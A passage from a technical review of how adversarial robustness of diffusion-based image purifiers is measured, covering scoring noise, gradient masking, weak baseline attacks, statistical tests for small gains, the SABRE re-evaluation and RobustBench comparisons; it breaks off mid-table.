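The single-run results span ten points, or six images, while the averaged results span just over three points. Scoring noise alone can produce a ten-point spread. If each of the 60 images had a 20% failure probability, a single-run score would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to the 5.36 that Du and colleagues observed. With 510 images, it would be about 1.8 points. Scoring noise could therefore easily produce a claimed gain of two or three points on a few dozen images scored once, and the choice of test images adds further error.

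A curve of accuracy against PGD steps has the same problem. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies image compression as a defence, but it also reports an attack on a diffusion purifier with nine denoising steps, on ImageNet at 8/255. The attack started from 64 images that the system classified correctly, and the purifier was run once after each of 100 PGD steps. Accuracy fell and then kept fluctuating. It averaged 28.1% over steps 50 to 100 and was 21.9% at its lowest, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly after every step.

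All three numbers come from one attack on one defence. The lowest reading is the least useful. With an average of 28.1% on 64 images, a single reading has a standard deviation of up to 5.6 points from chance alone, so a 6-point dip somewhere in dozens of readings is not evidence that the attack was stronger at that step. The average estimates how often the purifier survives one attempt. The 14.1%, or nine images, is the survival rate against an attacker who submits the image after every step and needs only one success.

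Because the accuracy never settles, an evaluator also cannot judge convergence by waiting for it to level off, as with a deterministic classifier. It is better to save the images from several late steps and score each set on many fresh runs of the purifier. Du and colleagues also recommend separating the attack from the scoring, because computing the perturbation is slow but the saved images can be scored again quickly. For their energy-based purifier, scoring took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

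### Does the worst run count?

Wang, Fu and colleagues, like Kassis and colleagues, argue that an attacker whose picture is rejected can send it again, and the purifier draws new noise each time. If the purifier fails with probability p on each attempt, at least one of M attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. At p = 2%, ten attempts succeed 18% of the time and a hundred attempts 87%. Wang, Fu and colleagues consider settings such as logins, where the system blocks the user after about ten failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often don't count failures, so the attacker can try as often as they like.

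Du and colleagues treat the purifier and classifier together as one deterministic classifier. Its output is the average of the raw class scores over infinitely many purifications, which they approximate with 50. On this view, an attack that stops at the first wrong label has often succeeded only because of one unlucky random purification. In an example image they plot, the loss at the first wrong label is much lower than the loss a few steps later, so the first image that fools the classifier is a weak adversarial example.

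They also tested this on an earlier attack, DiffAttack, which had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When they ran it on their own images and rescored the results, accuracy was 55.49% on a single run and 61.57% averaged over 50 runs. The different test images may explain part of the difference, but its direction supports their argument.

Both sides are measuring something real, and the right rule depends on how the defence will be used:

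- **Worst-of-N** suits a system that purifies once per request and allows repeated requests. N should be the number of attempts the system permits, and the clean accuracy next to it should use the same N.
- **A majority vote or an average** suits a system that really does purify every image many times before it answers. It says little about a system that purifies once.
- **A single run**, over a large test set, estimates how often one attempt fails.

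Scoring each image with a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the average survival rate for one attempt, although Kassis and colleagues call the method statistically invalid and Wang, Fu and colleagues say that it underestimates p. One run is a poor estimate of p for a single image, but the errors cancel over a whole test set. The score doesn't measure the risk from repeated attempts, which depends on how p varies across images. The main weakness of single-run results in the literature is that the test sets are often too small for the errors to cancel.

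Averaging over runs moves the defence's prediction toward what most runs give, so it can raise or lower accuracy. Du and colleagues found that averaging 50 runs raised DiffPure's accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Under the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, where most runs were already wrong, accuracy fell slightly. More runs also take longer: on the hardware Kassis and colleagues used, purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds for one run, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128.

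### Is the protection from randomness real?

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tried to separate a purifier's own robustness from the effect of its random noise. They fixed the noise, so the attacker optimised against the same run that would later classify the image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a diffusion purifier had 71.9% accuracy under PGD with fresh noise, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% with the noise fixed. On ImageNet at 4/255, with BPDA in place of exact gradients, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%.

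The noise matters this much because it largely determines what the purifier returns. Liu and Wei compared the directions in which the purifier moved an image. The directions had a correlation of only 0.22 when they changed the noise and kept the image the same, compared with 0.93 when they changed the image slightly and kept the noise. With the noise fixed, the purifier also shrank a small neighbourhood of images to 0.24 of its original radius. They explain the 23.7% that survives by this compression, so the purifier has some robustness that doesn't depend on the noise being random.

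They call the rest a randomness residual and attribute it to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. In their view EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimises against the average of many runs and is then tested on a single run with new noise. They measured a correlation of only 0.17 between EOT's perturbation and the one computed for the fixed noise.

The measurements are convincing, but gradient masking is not quite the right name for the whole residual. In the earlier example of a purifier with two equally likely kinds of run, an attacker who knows which kind is coming always succeeds, so accuracy with fixed noise is 0%. An attacker who does not know can succeed at most half the time, whatever gradients they have. The remaining 50% is real protection against a single attempt, but it almost disappears against ten. Liu and Wei's transfer test supports this, since perturbations computed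 for one fixed draw of noise left 77.4% accuracy on another draw, so a perturbation that breaks one run is usually harmless on the next.

Some of the residual comes from a weak attack. Exact-gradient attacks with 20 or more runs per gradient left DiffPure at 43.53% in Du and colleagues' single-run tests and 48.05% in Kassis and colleagues', and *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% with exact gradients and many runs. These are all well below Liu and Wei's 59.3% with EOT. The purifiers and classifiers differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the weak attack accounts for a third to a half of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7%. The rest, perhaps 20 points, holds only if the attacker cannot predict the noise. An operator who fixes the random seed to get reproducible labels loses those points and should expect something nearer 23.7%.

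The noise added at the start seems to matter more than the noise in the denoising steps. When *ADBM* replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell only from 45.83% to 41.21%, and its clean accuracy rose from 90.49% to 93.50%.

Voting over many runs keeps some of this protection and removes chance failures, since the attacker needs one perturbation that works against most draws of the noise. But the protection is specific to small ℓ∞ changes. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that alters the image smoothly over neighbouring pixels and limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. Against a majority vote of 128 runs, it left DiffPure with 3.13% accuracy on the larger classifier.

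## How a weak or finished attack limits the gain a purifier can show

Papers usually report a purifier's gain as the difference in measured robust accuracy between a classifier with the purifier and the same classifier without it. An attack that fails against either system therefore makes the measured gain too large or too small.

### Gain and headroom

Let C be the clean accuracy of the purified system, R its robust accuracy, and R₀ the robust accuracy of the classifier alone, all on the same images and at the same budget. Then:

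measured gain = R − R₀

headroom = C − R₀

Under a correct attack, the gain R − R₀ cannot exceed the headroom C − R₀. The attacker may leave any image unchanged, so robust accuracy R is never higher than clean accuracy C, and subtracting R₀ from both gives the bound. The difference between headroom and gain is C − R, the accuracy the purified system loses under attack.

Suppose a classifier keeps 88% accuracy under a weak attack, and the purified system has 91% clean accuracy. Even a purifier that removed every perturbation would show a gain of at most 3 points. If a stronger attack reduces the unpurified classifier's accuracy to 0%, the same purifier can show a gain of up to 91 points. If the purified system had only 87% clean accuracy, the purifier would appear to do harm under the weak attack, however much protection it gave.

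Let a be the amount by which the measurement overstates R, and b the amount by which it overstates R₀. Both measurements are upper bounds, so neither a nor b can be negative, and:

measured gain = true gain + a − b

A weak attack on the bare classifier overstates its robust accuracy and hides a real gain from purification, while a weak attack on the purified system overstates that system's robust accuracy and creates a false gain. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but a measured gain is not generally an upper bound on the true gain. It becomes one when the attack reduces the bare classifier to 0% accuracy, because a stronger attack cannot lower that figure further.

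### One purifier, two gains

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, tested a diffusion purifier that adds its noise unevenly. It adds more where the image's faint, mostly high-frequency components lie, since their measurements showed that adversarial perturbations concentrate there. While denoising, it keeps the coarse structure of the input, a technique it takes from an earlier purifier called FreqPure. The classifier was CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match pictures with text, which can label CIFAR-10 images without further training. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the results were:

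| | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 55.86% | 0.00% |
| CLIP with MANI-Pure | 92.58% | 93.16% |
| Measured gain | 36.7 points | 93.2 points |
| Headroom, at 94.14% clean accuracy | 38.3 points | 94.1 points |

The gain from MANI-Pure is more than twice as large under AutoAttack as under PGD, although accuracy with MANI-Pure hardly changes. Nearly all the difference comes from the model without purification, on which AutoAttack broke 286 images that PGD did not.

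The step size probably explains the failure. The paper lists a step size of 0.007 for all attacks unless it states otherwise. Ten ℓ2 steps of that size can move an image by at most 0.07, or 14% of the budget. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that changes each color value by about a third of a brightness level. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ten steps of 0.007 can cross the whole allowed range, and the same attack left CLIP with 2.15% accuracy. The ℓ2 attack also fell short on ImageNet, where it left CLIP with 31.60% accuracy and AutoAttack left it with 0.10%.

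This weak baseline affects only the claim about how much a purifier improves on having no defence. The ranking of purifiers under one attack stays the same, because the same R₀ is subtracted from every purifier's score.

### When the bare classifier is already at zero

When the bare classifier's score R₀ is zero, the gain equals the purified system's score R. More steps, more restarts or a better loss cannot lower R₀ further, so they can change only R, and the gain then depends on how well the evaluator attacked the purifier.

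DiffPure's early results show how much the measured gain depends on the attack. When Nie and colleagues generated AutoAttack images against the classifier alone at 8/255, the classifier scored 0.00% and DiffPure 89.58%, a gain of almost 90 points. Under Square Attack, the classifier scored 0.33% and DiffPure 85.42%. Their adaptive version of AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 70.64%, and later tests with exact gradients reduced it to less than 50%, while the classifier alone stayed near 0%. Nie and colleagues argued that DiffPure did not depend on gradient masking because its accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under adaptive AutoAttack. This is weak evidence, because random outputs disrupt Square Attack too.

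MANI-Pure's gain of 93.2 points therefore depends on how strong the attacks on the purifier were. Huang and colleagues chose ten PGD steps as a balance between thoroughness and computation, based on a plot of accuracy against the number of steps. The undefended models' accuracy fell steeply towards zero, while the purified systems' accuracy changed little. But a purified system's curve is also flat when PGD follows a useless gradient.

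The paper's comparison results for DiffPure suggest that the gradient was the problem. With DiffPure in front of CLIP on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.52% on clean images, 85.55% under ten-step ℓ∞ PGD and 85.35% under AutoAttack. The attacks lowered accuracy by only about one point, or five or six images. With DiffPure in front of WRN-28-10, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the same paper reports that accuracy fell from 90.07% to 56.84% under PGD.

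*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had already published the same two WRN-28-10 figures for DiffPure with FreqPure, the paper's own purifier. Its PGD attack took 200 steps, averaged each gradient over 20 runs and used a shortened copy of the purifier to compute gradients. Huang and colleagues probably copied the numbers. If they attacked MANI-Pure with ten steps, as their stated settings imply, then its 61.32% on this classifier was measured under a much shorter attack than FreqPure's 59.39%.

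The change of classifier might explain some of DiffPure's resistance, but CLIP alone has almost no robustness. On ImageNet, the ten-step attack also lowered the accuracy of CLIP with DiffPure by 28 points, so the combination is not hard to attack in general.

The ranking of the attacks by strength is also suspicious. Against MANI-Pure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, BPDA left 88.67% accuracy, PGD 91.02% and AutoAttack 92.19%. Pei and colleagues had found BPDA by far the weakest of the three on FreqPure, where it left 89.07%, against 77.35% for AutoAttack and 59.39% for PGD. If BPDA's crude gradient works better than the supposedly more accurate ones, those are probably wrong. Huang and colleagues also weakened AutoAttack by running its standard version, which uses one purifier run per gradient, whereas Pei and colleagues used the version for random defences, which averages over several.

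Evaluators could use DiffPure as a control, since its weakness is well documented. An attack that lowers DiffPure's accuracy by only one point is too weak to measure the robustness of a similar purifier.

If the attack budget is so large that accuracy is zero with and without the purifier, the measured gain is also zero, whatever the purifier does at smaller budgets. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI models, uses the label "saturated" for a similar case, in which an attack never succeeded under either of the conditions compared. A curve of accuracy over several budgets avoids the problem.

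### How many images a gain rests on

The abstract of *MANI-Pure* claims a 2.15-point improvement in robust accuracy. This is its lead over the purifier CLIPure under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, where MANI-Pure scores 92.19% and CLIPure 90.04%. On 512 images, that is 472 correct against 461, a difference of 11 images. MANI-Pure's lead over the next-best purifier, FreqPure at 90.82%, is 1.37 points, or seven images.

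The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is 1.8 points here. The lead over CLIPure is about 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 5.6 points, and the lead over FreqPure is 0.8 standard errors. Even the perfect purifier in the earlier example, which has 3 points of headroom, would lead the bare classifier by only 1.6 standard errors on 512 images.

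This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different images, but both purifiers were tested on the same images, although each faced its own attacked versions. An image that is easy for one system tends to be easy for the other, so the two scores rise and fall together when the sample changes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about tests of language models and calls the paired comparison a "free" reduction in variance.

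McNemar's test is the usual paired test for right-or-wrong results. It ignores the images on which the systems agree and counts the others:

- b is the number of images that only system A gets right.
- c is the number that only system B gets right.

If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and b should be close to half of b + c. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For MANI-Pure and CLIPure, b − c must be 11, but their accuracies do not determine b and c separately:

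| Only MANI-Pure right (b) | Only CLIPure right (c) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 31 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 51 | 40 | 0.3 |

The same 2.15-point difference can be strong evidence or almost none. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes, for software agents, that two averages are not enough to reconstruct a paired comparison, so evaluators have to keep the result for each item.

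Lin and colleagues compared two purifiers on 60 attacked web-shop pages. The one with a fixed noise level kept 75.0% accuracy (95% interval 63.3% to 85.0%), and SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each input, kept 56.7% (43.3% to 68.3%). These intervals overlap, but when the researchers resampled the pages 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time, the interval for the 18.3-point gap ran from 8.3 to 30.0 points, which excludes zero. On 273 new pages, the gap was 17.9 points.

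Developers who try many settings and keep the one that does best on the test images are partly selecting for luck, and testing on new images guards against this. MANI-Pure has at least two such settings, the number of frequency bands and the strength of the weighting, and an 11-image lead could shrink on images that weren't used to choose them.

Repeated runs measure only some of the uncertainty. Pei and colleagues ran FreqPure three times on a fixed set of 512 images and report a mean robust accuracy of 77.35% under AutoAttack. They count this as an improvement of 0.27 points over the best earlier purifier, but the standard deviation between their runs was 2.14 points. The standard deviation also leaves out the error from the choice of images, because all three runs used the same ones.

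*TARO* (2026) tested a new diffusion purifier on 64 images, in three trials, against Kassis and colleagues' smooth-perturbation attack. The new purifier kept 90.1% accuracy and DiffPure kept 0.0%. If the trials reused the same images, the 95% interval for the new purifier runs from about 80% to 95%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The gap could exist because the attack works on DiffPure but not on the new purifier.

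### SABRE

Two errors inflated the published gain of SABRE, a defence by Diallo and Patras accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. SABRE filters the input and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) re-evaluated the defence using their code and included their replies.

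A correct attack could not have produced some of the published numbers. On a dataset of spoken commands, SABRE had 83.57% accuracy without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. The gain under PGD therefore exceeded the headroom by 12 points, whatever the baseline. The developers replied that SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and that the clean recordings also contained noise. This may explain why accuracy rose, but an attacker could still keep it at 83.57% by leaving the recordings unchanged.

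SABRE also kept 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every image grey and so reduce any classifier to guessing. The developers accepted this argument in theory but answered that no attack was guaranteed to find such images. But the attacker does not need to search for them, because setting every pixel to mid-grey is enough.

The baseline was also wrong. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the SABRE paper reported an accuracy of about 30% for ordinary adversarial training, where Carlini expected more than 90%. A defence that scored 93% would show a gain of about 63 points over the reported baseline, but less than 3 over the one Carlini expected. The developers said they had trained the baseline with 7-step PGD instead of the usual 40 steps. That may be why it was weak, but a gain over a badly trained baseline does not show that SABRE improves on adversarial training.

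Carlini then broke four successive versions of the code:

1. **The original release.** The developers had wrapped the filter in BPDA, although it was already differentiable, so the attack replaced a useful gradient with a poor one. Removing the wrapper, a change to one line, cut accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 to below 5%, and raising the number of steps from 7 to 100 cut it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.
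2. **A version with rounding.** The developers added a step that rounded MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 and CIFAR-10 pixels to one decimal place. They had written a supposedly differentiable rounding function, but its slope was negative almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from adversarial examples. Here BPDA was the right tool. With it, Carlini's attack succeeded on 21% of MNIST images and on every CIFAR-10 image, although he had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself. Earlier researchers had reported a 13% success rate against rounding alone on MNIST, so SABRE seemed to make rounding less effective.
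3. **A version with hidden rounding.** The next release included a trained CIFAR-10 model and appeared to keep 90% accuracy. One line rounded the network's inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini disabled the line during the attack, restored it for scoring, and measured 0%.
4. **A version without rounding.** On this release, the developers' own PGD attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

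The developers said the fourth version matched their original experiments. But they had earlier described rounding as a necessary part that they had accidentally left out of the first release. According to Carlini, the developers did not check the adversarial examples he sent them for the fourth version.

They also defended their choice of attacks, saying they had understood "adaptive" to mean picking the strongest of several existing attacks for each sample and had considered gradient-free attacks outside their scope. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. A gradient-free attack would have been a useful check because it would not have followed the reversed gradient in the second version.

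### Images that no longer show their label

The headroom calculation assumes that every image the purified system classifies correctly without an attack could also be classified correctly under attack. This may overestimate the headroom at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, because some changes within that budget alter what a person sees in the image.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the errors of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. For 39% of those,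 the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

If people also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues got a similar limit, near 90% with unlimited computation, using formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data.

Any attacker can use the same 727 images against a purified classifier, because they are within the budget for every system. To score well above 90%, a purifier would have to recover the original label from pictures in which people see another class or nothing clear. MANI-Pure's 92.19% under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 1.7 points above the human estimate. This alone does not prove that the attack failed, because the test used only 512 images and a classifier may detect traces of the original that people miss. But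 it is another reason to doubt the figure, along with DiffPure's one-point loss in the same test.

The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people who all worked on the study. It also covers only images made to fool a network, and images made to fool people might lower it further.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Without the 727 invalid images, their network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. The network has not changed, so scores with and without the removal are not comparable. They checked only images that the network got wrong, so the removal could only raise its score. A fair comparison of purifiers needs one list of excluded images for all of them, because otherwise each developer would be removing their own defence's failures.

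### Ways to report a gain

The choice of measure can change which purifier looks best. The table shows five purifiers that Huang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Without a purifier, CLIP scored 0.00%, so each purifier's gain in percentage points equals its robust accuracy. Lee and Kim proposed the REAP purifier.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Gain | Share of headroom |
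|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 81.45% | 80.08 points | 98.3% |
| DiffPure | 86.52% | 85.35 points | 98.6% |
| CLIPure | 93.55% | 90.04 points | 96.2% |
| FreqPure | 91.77% | 90.82 points | 99.0% |
| MANI-Pure | 94.14% | 92.19 points | 97.9% |

**Share of headroom** is the gain divided by the headroom. It corrects for a weak attack on the bare classifier. For MANI-Pure at the ℓ2 budget, the share is 96% with ten-step PGD and 99% with AutoAttack, although the gains are 36.7 and 93.2 points. However, a purifier can raise its share by damaging clean images, because lower clean accuracy means less headroom. REAP has a higher share than MANI-Pure, although its accuracy on attacked images is 12 points lower. The share is also unstable when the headroom is small. With 3 points of headroom on 512 images, one image changes it by 6 or 7 percentage points.

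**Error reduction** is the gain divided by the original error rate. CLIPure made 51 errors and MANI-Pure 40, so the difference of 2.15 points is also a 22% reduction in errors. Both figures are correct, but 22% sounds much larger and obscures the fact that the difference is only 11 errors. SABRE's drop in attack success from 29% to 11% was likewise reported as three times the robustness. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, treats absolute differences with paired intervals as the main result and gives relative percentages only beside them, because a low baseline inflates the percentages.

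**Clean-correct subsets** leave out images that a system already gets wrong without an attack. The result depends on which system is used to select the images. Lin and colleagues attacked only the new pages that the undefended agent answered correctly, 273 out of 300. If a purifier spoils one of these pages, that still counts as an error. Selecting the images that the purified system gets right without an attack would hide this damage. For a deterministic system with R₀ at zero, accuracy under attack on those images equals the share of headroom, R/C, so it also favours purifiers that damage clean images.

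The gain in points is the safest headline number, provided that the paper also prints C, R and R₀ so that readers can calculate the share of headroom and the error reduction. It still mixes robustness with lost clean accuracy when two purifiers alter images by different amounts. Lin and colleagues therefore compared defences at matched losses of clean accuracy, setting each simple filter to the strength that lost the most without exceeding the purifier's own loss of 3.0 points. At that setting, the best filter kept 40.0% accuracy against perturbations hardened to survive web processing, and the purifier kept 85.0%. Stronger JPEG compression kept 68.3%, but it lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy, too much for a matched comparison.

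## Comparing purification with classifiers that are already robust

A purifier's gain can also look small because the classifier behind it is already robust. An adversarially trained network, one trained on attacked images, resists small input changes without an extra component at prediction time.

The best CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench in April 2026 was the network from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study, trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. For ImageNet at 4/255, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that the leaderboard's best score at the time was 59.6%, with 78.9% clean accuracy.

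On classifiers that are already robust, attacks probably stop improving close to the true limit of what an attack can achieve. For eleven CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, the developers ran an additional attack that targets several wrong classes in turn, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

### What a purifier can add and what it can break

The leading CIFAR-10 network is 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which in theory leaves a purifier plenty of room to improve accuracy. Some of that loss can't be recovered, because many of the attacked images that the network misclassified no longer clearly showed their label.

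A purifier can also lower a robust classifier's accuracy under attack, because the classifier already gets most attacked images right and the purifier may spoil some of them. An undefended classifier with 0% robust accuracy cannot get worse under attack. Suppose a robust classifier gets 920 of 1,000 images right without an attack and 660 under attack. A purifier that repairs a tenth of the 260 errors the attack caused corrects 26 images. If it also spoils 4% of the 660 that were already right, it loses about 26, so there is no net gain. Spoiling 4% of the correctly classified clean images would lower clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

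Most purifiers are networks that were not trained to resist attacks, so a purifier combined with a robust classifier may be easier to fool than the classifier alone.

A small gain from purification may be measurement error. AutoAttack measures the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers accurately, so almost all the error falls on the purified system and inflates the gain. If the purifier disturbs the gradient a little, AutoAttack fails on a few more images, which appears as a gain of a percentage point or two.

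RobustBench has four clear cases of this, three on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard and one on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard. In each, developers added a component to a robust network, and a better attack followed:

| Added component | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
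| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

These components work inside the network instead of on the image, but their gains are calculated the same way. MeanSparse removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages, so its gradient is zero around each average. A stronger attack, Auto-PGD with BPDA, replaces that gradient with an approximation. Under this attack, gains of 1.0 to 4.7 points became losses of 0.4 to 2.4 points. The smallest loss is weak evidence that MeanSparse hurts, since the true accuracy of the network alone may also be slightly lower than measured.

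### Nine defences against their own classifiers

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, made this comparison for nine defences that run an iterative procedure on every input at prediction time. Seven purify the image and two adjust the network's internal state. The team designed an attack for each complete system on CIFAR-10 and set the result beside the accuracy of the unchanged classifier. The budget was 8/255, except for one defence tested at 2/255:

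| Defence | Published | Adaptive attack | Classifier alone | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Purifier with a hand-made objective and random noise | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Purifier with a hand-made objective, no noise | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purifier with a learned objective | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purifier that draws on extra images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
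| Corrections to each layer (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Self-supervised purifier | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purifier with a single gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every published figure was too high, by 4.7 to 52.5 points. Four defences beat their unchanged classifier, but those classifiers had little or no robustness, and none of the defended systems reached 34%. Of the five defences that started from an already robust classifier, one tied with it and the other four lost between 1.0 and 5.5 points. The smaller losses could be chance, as the SODEF test used 1,000 images and so has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

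RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the purifier's accuracy from the published 79.2% to exactly that of the classifier alone. The whole published gain had therefore come from misleading gradients that weakened the earlier attacks.

Grey-box tests on robust classifiers can overstate a defense's robustness, as they did for SODEF. SODEF's original evaluation also tested the full system on perturbations that AutoAttack had computed against the classifier alone. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and on a robust classifier it fails on most images, so most of the test images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD on every image and kept the changes that raised the loss most, whether or not they fooled the classifier. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% under the first kind of test and 52.2% under the second.

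### A front end that outscored the leaderboard

Boytsov and colleagues found that a purifier-like component can score as well as the best defenses without doing anything useful. They placed a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection, which adds the input to the output of the network's layers. They trained the denoiser on attacked images for at most one epoch, at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Its output stayed close to its input, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

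The table shows accuracy with the front end. Without it, PGD left both classifiers at 0%:

| Attack | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 82% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 88% | 79% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 48% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 21% |
| PGD with BPDA, ten steps | 0% | 0% |

This front end has no rounding step and no randomness, and the team checked for numerical faults. Its gradient is correct but still useless to an attacker. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded, so adversarial examples remain. This reverses the usual order, because on ordinary adversarially trained networks, gradient attacks were stronger than a version of PGD that estimates gradients from loss values. Another sign that gradient attacks miss adversarial examples here is that accuracy with the front end fell slowly as the perturbation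 budget grew and did not reach zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker may replace the image entirely.

The decisive attack was BPDA with the identity, which computes the classifier's gradient as if the front end were absent. This approximation fails on DiffPure because diffusion suppresses many of the attacker's changes, but it works well here because the front end leaves them almost unaltered.

Square Attack would have given this defence away in a standard AutoAttack run. Boytsov and colleagues therefore built three such systems and let chance pick one for each prediction, which disrupts Square Attack. The best of these random ensembles beat the RobustBench leaders of the time on three datasets:

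| Dataset | Best on RobustBench | Random ensemble, AutoAttack | Random ensemble, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 74% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 54% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 59.6% | 63% | 0% |

The ensemble's AutoAttack scores have 99% margins of error of 5 to 9 points, so its leads on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could be due to chance. Even statistically significant leads would mean little, because the ensemble's real accuracy is near zero.

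A robust classifier behind the front end made the masking stronger. With classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255, the random ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 18.2% under perturbations computed on the classifier alone. With classifiers trained at 8/255, the two accuracies were 80.2% and 45.2%.

Randomness alone does not explain this. AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles of three adversarially trained architectures without front ends. But AutoAttack's suggested version for random defences leaves out Square Attack, so evaluators who use it have no gradient-free check. Most purifiers are random, and Pei and colleagues used that version on FreqPure.

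### Why RobustBench leaves most purifiers out

In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues give a reason for each of their three restrictions. If gradients are zero, an evaluator must use gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or a substitute chosen for each defence. Random outputs make gradient estimates noisy and the meaning of robust accuracy less clear. An optimisation loop inside the prediction makes backpropagation difficult or extremely computationally demanding.

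Tailored attacks can deal with all of this, but the RobustBench site says that such evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". Its developers chose to report reliable numbers for some defences rather than doubtful numbers for all. They accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the restrictions if a dependable standard test appears. The rules therefore don't settle whether purification can work, but they do leave purifier developers to choose their own adversarially trained baselines as well as their own attacks.

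### Three purifiers of 2026

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches the neighbourhood of the input for an image that a score network reconstructs well after added noise. It fixes the noise in advance, so it is deterministic. *NADD* adds far more noise than DiffPure does, then pulls the image back towards the input while denoising. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the image until a model that fills in hidden patches can reconstruct it well. Its best version also fine-tunes that model with a classification loss.

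All three teams tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same classifier architecture, WRN-28-10. The last row gives the best adversarially trained network of that architecture on RobustBench:

| System | Clean accuracy | PGD or BPDA, 200 steps | AutoAttack | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurSAMERE | 84.6% | 67.9% (BPDA, no EOT) | – | 1,000 |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% (PGD, 20 runs per gradient) | 71.09% | 512 |
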